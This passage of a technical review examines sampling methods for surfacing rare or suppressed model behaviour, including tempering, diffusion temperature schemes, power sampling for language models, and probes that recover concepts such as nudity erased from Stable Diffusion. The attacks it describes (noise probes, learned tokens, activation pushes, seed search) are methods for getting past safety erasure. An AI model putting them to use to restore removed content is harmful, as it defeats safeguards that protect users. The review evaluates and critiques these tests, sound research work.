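1. The chain takes Langevin steps at its current temperature.
2. From time to time, it proposes a move to the next higher or lower temperature, without changing x.
3. It accepts the move with probability min(1, p_new(x)/p_old(x)), where p_old and p_new are the distributions at the current and the proposed temperature.

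The tester keeps only the samples from the lowest temperature. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, these follow the original distribution. In the two-curve example, simulated tempering would therefore produce the rare mode in 0.1% of those samples, so the tester can use it to measure a small weight correctly. The visits at high temperature are more useful for a tester who only wants to find the mode.

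In *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II*, Ge, Lee and Risteski (2020) proved that this method is efficient when all modes have the same shape and differ only in position and weight. The running time then grows at most as a power of the dimension, the distance of the modes from the centre, and 1/w, where w is the weight of the rarest mode. A rarer behaviour therefore takes longer to reach, but the time does not grow exponentially, as it does with barrier height in plain Langevin dynamics. The method also needs the density, at least up to a constant factor, to decide whether to accept a change of temperature. A diffusion network supplies only the score, so a tester would have to estimate the density separately.

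The condition on shapes is necessary. The same paper shows that if two Gaussians differ in variance by even a constant factor, any algorithm that can look up only the density and its gradient needs exponential time to match the general guarantee.

Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018), in *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*, give a formula that explains what goes wrong for tempering. If a mode has weight w and standard deviation s in each of d dimensions, its weight at temperature T is proportional to

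w^(1/T) · s^(d(1 − 1/T))

The first factor helps rare modes, while the second favours wide ones and grows or shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For a rare mode with an original weight of 0.1%, raising the temperature to 4 gives:

| Dimensions | Share if both modes are equally wide | Share if the rare mode is half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 15% | 1 in 180,000 |

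In ten dimensions, the mode's narrowness cancels all the benefit of raising the temperature, and in 20, raising it makes the mode much rarer than before. Images have many thousands of dimensions, so small differences in width can outweigh any difference in weight. Flattening a distribution over text has a similar effect, where gibberish gains the most probability because there are so many gibberish strings.

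Tawn and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the weights constant at every temperature, but it requires the locations of the peaks, which a tester looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have.

Flattening a model's distribution can even help remove a behaviour. Memorised text forms sharp peaks in a language model's distribution. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) first raise the temperature to lower these peaks, then multiply each token's probability by a small classifier's estimate that it belongs to the material to keep. They prove that without the first step, even a slightly inaccurate classifier can leave much of a sharp peak in place. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the method removed the targeted material better than the alternatives they tested. A higher temperature may therefore weaken a narrow memory instead of helping it return.

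Newer proofs don't require all modes to have the same shape. Han, Iyer and Slepčev (2025), in *Polynomial Complexity Sampling from Multimodal Distributions Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, analyse a method that cools a population of chains in stages. After each stage, it copies chains in regions that become more probable at the next temperature and drops others. The computation needed grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/temperature, while for plain Langevin dynamics it grows exponentially. Son reduced the fourth power to the second with a related method that weights each chain instead of copying it.

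Neither result contradicts the exponential lower bound. The powers don't depend on the dimension, but the constants in front of them depend on the distribution and can be very large. Both proofs also assume that every mode keeps a substantial share of the probability throughout the cooling, which may not be true of a mode that fine-tuning has made very rare.

### What temperature means in a diffusion model

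In plain Langevin dynamics, adding noise is equivalent to raising the temperature, but this is not true of a diffusion model. The target at temperature T is again p^(1/T), where p is now the distribution of finished pictures. The score of this target is the original score divided by T, but dividing the network's score by T at every step does not generally sample from the target. This is because the network has learned the scores of p after noise is added, while the sampler needs the scores of p^(1/T) after noise is added, and dividing by T does not generally convert one into the other.

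In the two-curve example, flattening with T = 4 raises the rare mode's share to 15% and moves the average output from about −5 to −3.5. Blurring afterwards doesn't change the average, so the correct score at a noise level of 10 pulls samples towards −3.5. Dividing the score by T is equivalent to blurring first and then flattening. The blurring merges the two curves into a hump centred near −5, and flattening widens the hump but hardly moves it, so the score still pulls samples towards −5. Samples are therefore not pulled far enough towards the rare mode at the noisy stage, when the sampler is beginning to settle on a mode.

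Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion*, proved that this mismatch is general and derived an exact expression for it when the change in temperature is small. The expression depends on the denoising posterior, the distribution of clean outputs that could have produced a given noisy one. When that distribution is Gaussian, as it is whenever the clean data are Gaussian, its covariance is enough to correct the score. But a noisy output between two modes could have come from either mode, and there the covariance correction can fail badly. At one such point in their test, the true response of the score to a change in temperature was 1.91, while the covariance formula gave 11.37.

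*Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (Li, Aksan and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical way to approximate tempered sampling. When modes are well separated, dividing the score by T gives them roughly the right new weights but makes each mode's variance T times too large, which blurs the images. Li and colleagues correct for this by giving the network a noise variance that is 1/T of the actual value, then dividing the resulting score by T.

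They tested this on a toy mixture of three modes with weights of 80%, 10% and 10%. At a temperature of 2, the two small modes should each have received 20.7% of the samples, but they received 16.7% and 19.2%. At a temperature of 10, each should have received 30.9%, and they received 22.7% and 30.9%. Some shortfall is expected because the derivation assumes separate modes, and the modes overlap at high noise levels.

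The timing of the temperature increase also matters. Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature only during the first third of the steps changed the overall composition of the pictures, while raising it only during the last third changed just the fine details. A tester who wants to bring back a missing object should therefore raise the temperature early.

In real image models, the gains were small. The researchers chose a temperature of about 1.14 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 1.06 for the larger SDXL. By the formula for equally wide modes, a mode with a probability of 0.1% would rise to only 0.23% at the first setting and 0.15% at the second. For DiT, another model, they used a temperature of 5, which would raise the same mode to 20% by that formula. Yet a measure of the effective number of different pictures in a set rose only from 13.5 to 13.9, a change smaller than the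 error bars. These tests used ordinary prompts and models without erased concepts, so they don't show how high the temperature would have to be to bring back a suppressed picture.

Feynman–Kac correction runs many samples in parallel and reweights them to target the exact flattened distribution. In the same comparison, it produced pictures too noisy to use.

Some methods described as temperature control do not change the weights at all. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, multiply the score by a factor that depends on the noise level:

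(ησ² + 1) / (ησ²/k + 1)

Here η is the signal-to-noise ratio, σ is a setting for the assumed width of the modes, and k is the number by which the method divides their variance. At the start of sampling η is close to 0, so the factor is close to 1 and the method doesn't change which mode is chosen. Towards the end the factor approaches k, and each mode becomes wider if k is below 1 or narrower if it is above 1. Xu and colleagues call this a "local" temperature. Setting k to 0.93 improved the quality of Stable Diffusion 3's images, but in the two-curve example any value of k would leave the rare mode at about 0.1%. A tester who raised this kind of temperature and saw nothing new would therefore have learned little about suppressed modes.

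Changing the amount of fresh noise is not equivalent to changing the temperature. Protein designers, among others, often multiply the noise in every step by the same constant. Xu and colleagues explain that a constant factor has the wrong strength at most noise levels, because its effect is too strong early on and too weak later. In their toy tests, reducing the noise this way moved samples towards the central modes and lost some of the outer ones. A true change of temperature would not have done this to modes of equal weight and width. Increasing the noise, as the probe of Lu and colleagues does, doesn't sample from p^(1/T) either. If an erased picture appears, the tester therefore can't use the formulas for tempered weights to work out how common it was before.

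## Extra noise and new seeds in image models with erased concepts

There is no simple rule for how adding noise to a diffusion sampler changes the probability of each mode, so only experiments can show whether it brings back an erased concept. Researchers have tried both adding noise during sampling and changing the starting noise. Erased concepts come back, but many tests keep the best of several pictures, which makes it hard to tell how much the noise contributed.

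### How the erasure methods work

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, which link the words to parts of the picture. At every step, the prompt steers the half-finished picture in some direction. Lu and colleagues compared several ways of erasing a concept, such as churches:

- UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the word "church" leads to something else while other words keep their effect.
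- ESD fine-tunes the model so that the prompt "church" steers away from churches. The version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other parts of the network.
- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on pictures of churches. Lu and colleagues used 500 pictures per concept and usually only 60 training steps, because longer training damages the rest of the model.
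- STEREO searches for inputs that still produce churches, then fine-tunes the model to block those too.

Lu and colleagues class UCE and ESD as avoidance, which leaves the concept in the model, and gradient ascent as destruction. STEREO is harder to classify because it resists most of their tests but not all. The images that models produce in place of the concept roughly fit this division. After gradient ascent, a model tends to produce one consistent substitute. After ESD, it produces varied scenes, much as if it had received no prompt. However, a consistent substitute is not a reliable sign of destruction, since avoidance can also lead to one.

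### The noise-based probe

To look for leftover knowledge, Lu and colleagues changed the sampler and left the prompt and the weights alone. With σₜ set to its DDPM value, each step of their probe is

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √|1 − αₜ₋₁ − ησₜ²| · ε̂ + ησₜ · fresh noise

At η = 1, this is ordinary DDPM sampling. Above 1, the sampler adds more fresh noise than it takes away from the estimated noise. As long as the expression between the bars is positive, the noise in the picture after the step has a variance of

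1 − αₜ₋₁ + η(η − 1)σₜ²

The network was trained for a noise variance of only 1 − αₜ₋₁ at this step. At an η of 1.85, the actual variance is higher by about 1.6σₜ², so the picture is noisier than the step number indicates. The absolute-value bars keep the square root defined when η is large.

The researchers tried six values of η from 1.0 to 1.85, because higher values gave very noisy pictures and values below 0.95 gave blurry ones. At each η they also multiplied the fresh noise by each of four factors between 1.00 and 1.04, which made 24 pictures per prompt. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to pick the picture closest to the erased concept. The tests covered 13 concepts: ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

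The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. Textual Inversion learns an artificial word from 100 pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt that brings the concept back. The last column is calculated, as explained below.

| Method | One ordinary picture | Noise probe, best of 24 | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Most that 24 ordinary pictures could give |
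|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 66% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 59% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 21% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 13% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 0% |

For both versions of ESD, the probe recovered the concept more often than UnlearnDiffAtk, which ran 40 optimisation steps for each sample. Textual Inversion recovered it more often still, but it gets information about the concept from the 100 pictures, while the probe gets it only through CLIP's selection.

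That choice exaggerates the rise from 1.0% to 27.7%, because it compares one picture with the best of 24. The last column therefore gives the chance of at least one hit in 24 ordinary pictures, calculated from the one-picture rate. This is an upper limit, because prompts differ in difficulty and CLIP may overlook a hit. For UCE and ESD-x, the probe stayed far below the limit, so selection alone could explain its success. For ESD-u, the probe slightly exceeded the limit, but the 1.0% rate has a reported margin of 0.69 points, and a true rate of 1.4% would raise the limit to about 29%.

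For comparison, with DDPM, an ordinary stochastic sampler, the classifier recognised the concept in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. DDIM with η set to 1, which should be equivalent, gave 13.8%, 20.6% and 18.3%. Lu and colleagues do not state whether CLIP chose these pictures from a larger set. If it did, the percentages would need to be interpreted differently.

If each figure comes from single pictures, ordinary fresh noise raised the rate for ESD-u from 1.0% to 13.0%, and the best of 24 ordinary DDPM pictures might well beat the probe. If CLIP instead chose the best of 24 pictures for the 13.0% figure too, the success rate per picture need only be about 0.6%, assuming equally difficult prompts. Ordinary noise may then have had no effect, and the probe's extra noise roughly doubled a very low rate.

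The results for gradient ascent and STEREO are a rough check on whether noisy pictures often pass for churches by accident. If they did, these two models should have produced many such pictures too, but they reached only 2.7% and 1.1% with the same 24 settings, CLIP selection and classifier. The check is imperfect because STEREO damaged unrelated concepts about as badly as gradient ascent did, and a model that draws everything badly will also produce fewer accidental hits.

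A further problem with the style results is that CLIP was used both to choose the picture and to score it, so a picture that CLIP scored wrongly could be chosen and then pass the test. For objects, a separate classifier scored the picture that CLIP had chosen.

### Why the proof cannot tell memory from chance

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise can recover an erased concept. It assumes that the erased model's noise estimate still contains weak traces of the concept at some half-finished pictures. For churches, the argument then runs as follows:

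1. Without fresh noise, the model avoids every half-finished picture that leads to a church, so the probability of a church is zero.
2. With fresh noise, the path is random. By a theorem of Stroock and Varadhan, it has a positive probability of coming close to one of those half-finished pictures.
3. Once there, the model may follow the remaining traces and complete the church, so a church has a positive probability.

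The zero in step 1 does not hold for all seeds. The deterministic sampler still starts from random noise, and Lu and colleagues themselves found the erased concept in 1.0% to 4.4% of the pictures that the ESD and UCE models made from ordinary prompts.

Step 2 is correct but applies to every model. The theorem is roughly that if noise acts in all directions, a random process has a positive probability of staying arbitrarily close to any given continuous path. Some such path leads from the starting noise to a picture of a church, and the same is true of any other picture. The process therefore has a positive probability of ending arbitrarily close to any given picture. This holds for a model that was never trained on pictures of churches, and even for an untrained network with smooth outputs, so the conclusion does not depend on the assumption about traces.

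A positive probability can also be far too small to matter. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a picture as 16,384 numbers before decoding it into pixels. The chance that standard Gaussian noise puts every one of them within 0.1 of a given target is at most about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. The proof would still hold if the probability of generating a church were this small.

As with text, only a measured rate above the guessing baseline is evidence that a model has kept something of the erased concept. The proof assumes that such traces exist, so an experiment would have to demonstrate them.

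A tester could check whether extra noise helps by drawing 24 pictures per prompt from the same erased model, with new seeds and no extra noise, and keeping the one with the highest CLIP score. A second set made with ordinary DDPM would separate the effect of normal noise from that of excess noise. Neither comparison requires training.

To test whether the model still contains the concept, researchers would need to run a control model, retrained without the concept, through the same 24 settings. Retraining Stable Diffusion without churches would be expensive, but a researcher could train one small image model on ten kinds of object and another on nine, then erase the tenth kind from the first model and compare the two. A simpler check, without retraining, is to prompt the erased model for golf balls, use CLIP to select the image most like a church, and count how often the classifier labels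 that image a church. This measures false positives from the selection and classification steps, but not what a model trained without churches would generate when prompted for one.

### The probe in a larger comparison

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested the noise probe alongside several interventions on activations. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 13 concepts: four objects, four painting styles, four characters or logos, and nudity. For each concept they used 20 prompts with ten seeds each, and kept only the cases where the original model produced the concept and the erased model did not.

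Many cases failed this condition because the erasure had not worked. In 21% of all cases, the original model drew the concept properly and the model with the concept supposedly erased still drew it. One method, SPEED, left so much of seven concepts intact that the researchers excluded its combinations with those concepts. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough usable cases.

The first run of the noise probe used a faulty sampler that differed from the reference version and produced nearly uniform pictures when η was above 1. The researchers discarded these pictures and regenerated them with a line-by-line copy of the reference code. They also found that a CLIP-based detector had accepted some all-black pictures as successes, so they gave a score of zero to any picture with almost no variation in brightness. With 24 pictures to choose from, one such mistake is enough to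 produce a false recovery.

Shi and colleagues' own method, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers trained it on the original model's activations, with pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a city pavement. They selected 30 features that responded to the concept in the original model and had lost much of this response after erasure. They then added the original model's average response for these features to the erased model's activations at every sampling step:

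h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one place in the network, v is the fixed direction that the selected features define there, and α sets the strength. As a control, they gave the same set of values to other, randomly chosen features and matched the overall size of the change. They ran the whole procedure once with each of two rules for choosing which layers to change.

The table shows average success over the 67 combinations. A combination counts as recovered if its success rate is at least 20 percentage points above the average for random features.

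| Intervention | Pictures per case | Average success | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise probe, default setting | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Noise probe, best of 24 | 24 | 39% | 38 |
| Selected features, layer rule A | 1 | 21% | 22 |
| Selected features, layer rule B | 1 | 40% | 38 |
| Random features | 1, averaged over 16 draws | 2% | – |

Almost all of the probe's success depends on having 24 pictures. Each picture has a 4% success rate, so the best of 24 could reach 62% if all cases were equally difficult. The measured 39% can therefore be explained without any special effect of the noise settings. Even random features, at 2% per picture, could in principle reach 38% if the researchers had also kept the best of 24. They did not test this, or the best of 24 plain seeds.

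The way they chose the cases also favours any new draw. Each case was one on which the erased model had failed with a particular seed, so its success rate without intervention is zero by construction. If the model still draws a cat for a third of all seeds, simply changing the seed will often succeed. Detailed results for five combinations suggest that this matters:

| Concept and method | Still drawn with ordinary prompts | Noise probe, best of 24 | Selected features, rule A |
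|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, ESD-x | 37% | 100% | 53% |
| Cat, UCE | 3% | 8% | 76% |
| Nudity, ESD-x | 32% | 82% | 41% |
| Nudity, ESD-u | 2% | 20% | 8% |
| Van Gogh, ESD-x | 27% | 0% | 0% |

Apart from Van Gogh, the noise probe worked better on concepts that the erased models still drew more often without it. This pattern is approximate because, in some cases, the detector's cutoff for counting a concept as still drawn was much lower than its cutoff for counting it as recovered. The recovery cutoff for Van Gogh was unusually high, at 0.951, which may explain why the probe recovered none. But the contrast is clear for cats after UCE, where noise hardly ever recovered the cat and a push in the right direction recovered it in three quarters of the cases. The noise probe's failure was therefore weak evidence that the model could no longer draw cats.

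The push contains information about cats, since its values come from the original model. When the researchers applied an early version of it to a model with cats erased and asked for dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for the random control. The push can therefore produce cats that the prompt didn't request. For this reason, Shi and colleagues treat its success as evidence that the erased model responds to a supplied push, and leave open how much information about cats the model retains. Testing the same push on a model that never learned about cats would show how much the push contributes by itself.

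The detectors also accepted incomplete pictures. Some images counted as recovered bicycles showed repeated bicycle frames that covered the whole picture and replaced the person in the prompt. For the painter Seurat, the success rate under ESD-x fell from 94% to 19% when the detector could choose the label "a pointillist painting" instead, because the intervention had mostly restored the dots.

The main experiment was exploratory because the researchers made some choices after seeing test results. They then ran a new test, with the procedure fixed in advance, on a model from which UCE had erased cats. The intervention succeeded in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features and 21 for the original model. In a separate sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A small test on the newer model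 FLUX.1-schnell was less convincing, with 11 successes in 48 for the selected features and 8 for random ones.

### Starting noise that leads back to the concept

The starting noise can be changed without changing the sampler. Another test by Lu and colleagues shows how much a good start can help. They let the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model do the rest. The classifier then recognised the concept in 62.1% of pictures for UCE, 36.9% for ESD-u and 21.2% for STEREO, although the STEREO model had scored 0.0% when it made the whole picture. Gradient ascent reached only 3.2%. After ten steps, a picture already contains some of the concept's layout, so part of this success is due to the original model.

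In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran the sampler backwards from pictures of an erased concept to find starting noise from which the erased model would reproduce them. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the average quality of the reproductions was at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 6% of the full brightness range.

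Such a starting point matters more if ordinary sampling could plausibly draw it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the likelihoods of these starting points and those of ordinary Gaussian noise, then divided it by the same distance for everyday photographs without the concept. A ratio of 1 means pictures of the erased concept have starting points as typical as those of other photographs, and a high ratio would suggest successful erasure. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many were similar to the ratio for the unerased model. The researchers conclude that the models still contain the concepts.

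The measure cannot support that conclusion by itself. For Gaussian noise z in 16,384 dimensions,

−log p(z) = ½‖z‖² + constant

so the likelihood depends only on the length of z. Ordinary noise has a length of about 128. Any vector of that length counts as typical, whatever picture it leads to. The chance of drawing a point near one particular vector is still practically zero.

An ideal deterministic sampler can also run backwards from any picture, including one of something the model never learned. The 16,384 numbers in the starting noise are then fitted to that picture, and they may hold much of the information instead of the model. Inverting pictures of an object absent from the training data would provide the missing baseline. If those reproductions were as good as the ones of the erased concept, and their starting points as typical, the test would provide little evidence about whether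 the model still remembers that concept.

### Concepts that return with ordinary seeds

Drawing the starting noise at random avoids this problem, because the result is a rate. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, gave 200 prompts for nudity to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and versions of it with nudity erased. They first used the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 random seeds per prompt. Among the prompts that had looked safe with the fixed seed, they counted how often nudity returned in the new pictures:

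| Method | Pictures with nudity, all prompts | Pictures with nudity, prompts that had looked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 70% |
| FMN | 81% | 55% |
| UCE | 33% | 25% |
| MACE | 31% | 22% |
| RECELER | 17% | 12% |
| ESD | 13% | 7% |
| ACE | 12% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2% | 1% |

The researchers call this "probabilistic forgetting". The fixed seed did not make the methods look much safer on average. ESD, for example, failed on 14.0% of pictures with the fixed seed and 12.8% with random seeds. The error comes from treating a prompt as safe after one picture. If all the apparently safe prompts had the same 7% failure rate under ESD, about three quarters would fail at least once in 20 draws.

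Prompts differ a great deal. The 86% of prompts that passed the first test failed in 7% of new pictures, so the overall failure rate of 12.8% implies that the other prompts failed in about half of theirs. The erasure had barely worked for those other prompts. Among the prompts that passed, the concept was rare but still appeared without extra noise, optimised inputs or selection.

The experiment lacks a model that never learned to draw nudity, and the detector may sometimes be wrong. But the detector flagged only 88 of SalUn's 4,000 pictures, so false alarms account for at most 2.2% of the 4,000. False alarms cannot explain the 33% for UCE unless they are much more common in pictures from other models. Human ratings of 2,000 pictures per method also agreed closely with the main automated results.

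### Training on the bad seeds

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to the way erasure methods choose their training noise. These methods usually draw it at random, so once a concept has become rare, most training pictures no longer contain it and teach the model little about how to suppress it. Their remedy is to draw 20 starting points, generate a picture from each and let a detector estimate the probability A that it shows the concept. Each starting point then gets the weight

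w = A / (average A + 0.0001)

Training uses only the four starting points with the highest weights. The small constant prevents division by a number close to zero once the concept has nearly disappeared.

With this change, the number of pictures containing nudity, out of 4,000, fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 693 to 326 for RECELER, from 1,142 to 638 for a method called EAP and from 491 to 60 for ACE. The evaluation used a different detector from the training, so the drop was not just a result of the models learning to evade the training detector. Attacks with optimised prompts also succeeded less often, which suggests that the change did more than suppress the concept for the sampled seeds. When the erased concept was an object, recognition of that object fell slightly for ESD but rose by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points for the other three methods, while the models drew other objects better.

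A method like this also makes later testing harder. After the improved version of ACE, nudity returned in 0.5% of new pictures for prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. At that rate, a tester would need to generate about 139 pictures from a prompt for an even chance of seeing nudity at least once.

In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) search for bad starting noise instead of waiting to draw it. They work with SD-Turbo, which makes a picture in one step. For a prompt that asks for the unwanted concept, they repeatedly change the starting noise ε in the direction that increases

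J(ε) = R(picture made from ε) + K(ε)

where R rewards pictures that match the prompt and look good, and K keeps ε close to ordinary Gaussian noise. The erasure method then trains on the best noise found, and the search starts again with the updated model. The table gives the number of pictures with explicit content before and after the researchers added this search:

| Method | 200 pictures, fixed seed | 4,000 pictures, 20 seeds per prompt |
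|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32 → 31 | 800 → 343 |
| RECELER | 44 → 7 | 675 → 65 |
| ACE | 27 → 21 | 559 → 206 |
| EAP | 12 → 14 | 297 → 168 |
| AGE | 13 → 15 | 374 → 308 |

For ESD, the fixed-seed test missed an improvement of more than half. A rate of 343 failures in 4,000 pictures is equivalent to about 17 in 200, but the fixed seed gave 31. If a benchmark uses the same starting noise for every prompt, one unusual seed can affect all 200 pictures, and adding more prompts will not average this out.

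Optimising the noise worked better than choosing the worst of a few random seeds. When the researchers selected from 4, 8 or 16 random candidates for ESD, the models produced 581, 732 and 833 explicit pictures respectively. With a version of the weighting method from *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* that used eight candidates instead of 20, the count was 412. The number of training steps does not explain the gain, since ESD with ordinary random noise and the same small number of steps produced 812.

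RECELER's 65 remaining failures are 1.6% of its pictures. At such a low rate, it matters how often the detector would flag pictures from a model that had never learned to draw explicit content, and measuring that would require a retrained control.

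## Samplers that work on whole sequences of text

Temperature changes the odds of each token without accounting for the text that could follow it. Other samplers compare complete answers. Some use only the probabilities the model gives those answers, while others also need a description of the behaviour the tester wants to find.

### Temperature and powers

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α and rescales the results:

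p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all possible answers. An α of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, a higher α sharpens it, and a lower α flattens it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sampling every token at a temperature of 1/α has the same effect.

In a made-up example, a model gives answers that are two tokens long. The first token is A 40% of the time, and the same second token always follows it. The other 60% of the time, the first token is B, and the second is one of three equally likely tokens.

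| Answer | Unchanged | T = 0.5 | α = 2 | T = 2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one starting with A | 40% | 30.8% | 57.1% | 44.9% | 32.0% |
| Each of the three starting with B | 20% | 23.1% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 22.7% |

Lowering the temperature favours B, the likelier first token. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours A, which leads to the likeliest single answer.

The two methods differ in when they rescale. Temperature sampling rescales at every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. The power distribution rescales only once, over complete answers. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a factor for each candidate token:

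ζ(token) = Σ p(continuation | token)^α

Multiplying each token's temperature-adjusted probability by ζ and rescaling gives the power distribution. With α = 2, ζ is 1 for A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for B, so the relative weights are 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 for A and 0.6² × 1/3 = 0.12 for B.

Neither raising α above 1 nor lowering it below 1 reliably brings back a rare answer. An α below 1 flattens the distribution, which makes a suppressed answer more likely relative to the usual one but, like any flattening, boosts nonsense even more. An α above 1 usually makes rare answers rarer still. For example, if a model gives one answer 99.9% of the time and a suppressed one 0.1% of the time, an α of 2 reduces the suppressed answer to about one in a million.

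A high α can bring back a suppressed answer if that answer always has the same wording and the usual answers vary. Suppose a model recites a memorised phone number once in 10,000 replies and otherwise gives one of a million equally likely replies. The recitation is then about 100 times as likely as any other single reply. At an α of 4, it makes up 99% of the output. A high α is less likely to bring back an answer when the model usually refuses, because models tend to word refusals in a few standard ways.

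### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible text. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts, so Z cancels out. Karan and Du's version writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The model adds a block, writing at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far. The model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest, again at a temperature of 1/α.
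3. The sampler replaces the old text y with the new text y′ with probability min(1, [p(y′)^α q(y|y′)] / [p(y)^α q(y′|y)]), where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds the next block.

The ratio of the q terms corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. With enough rounds, the results follow the power distribution. Karan and Du used an α of 4. For a mathematics answer of average length, their method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

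They compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval, a programming benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
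| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen gained on MATH500. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO on Phi means little, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Still, Karan and Du nearly matched the results of a successful RL run without any training, reward or answer key. With repeated attempts at MATH500, power sampling also solved more problems than the GRPO model, so its answers had not lost variety in the same way.

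Since p(y)^α equals p(y) exp((α − 1) log p(y)), the power distribution is what ideal RL with a KL penalty would produce if the reward were the answer's own log-probability and β were 1/(α − 1). Power sampling therefore promotes any answer that is already likely under the model, including a wrong one.

### A test on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) tested the same algorithm, with an α of 4, on newer models. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the share of correct answers in three base models by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points over ordinary sampling with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The RL-trained versions of those models were still about 10 points ahead. Karan and Du's gains were probably larger in part because their ordinary sampling didn't use a reduced temperature.

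On the AIME competition problems, power sampling showed no consistent gain:

| Model and year of the problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

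It scored about 6 to 14 points below RL. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Each repetition can make the next one easier to predict, so the model may assign a loop a high probability, and a high α would then favour it.

Even on MATH-500, power sampling mainly made the 4-billion-parameter model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with ordinary sampling.

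Other experiments in the paper show that the base model had abilities that power sampling did not bring out. On 120 AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0% in one attempt, and its RL-trained version solved 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. Because the word is the same for every problem, it can't contain the answers, so the base model must already have been able to produce these extra solutions.

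The researchers then replaced the base model's token with the RL model's most likely token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised the score to 18.4%. However, 4% of an average response is about 250 tokens, which can contain much of the solution, so the result doesn't show that the base model could have found the solutions on its own.

Success with power sampling is good evidence that a base model already has an ability, because nothing outside the model supplies the answer. Failure is only weak evidence that the ability is missing, because power sampling favours likely answers and can miss solutions that the model would reach just by starting with a different first word.

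### Why text chains get stuck

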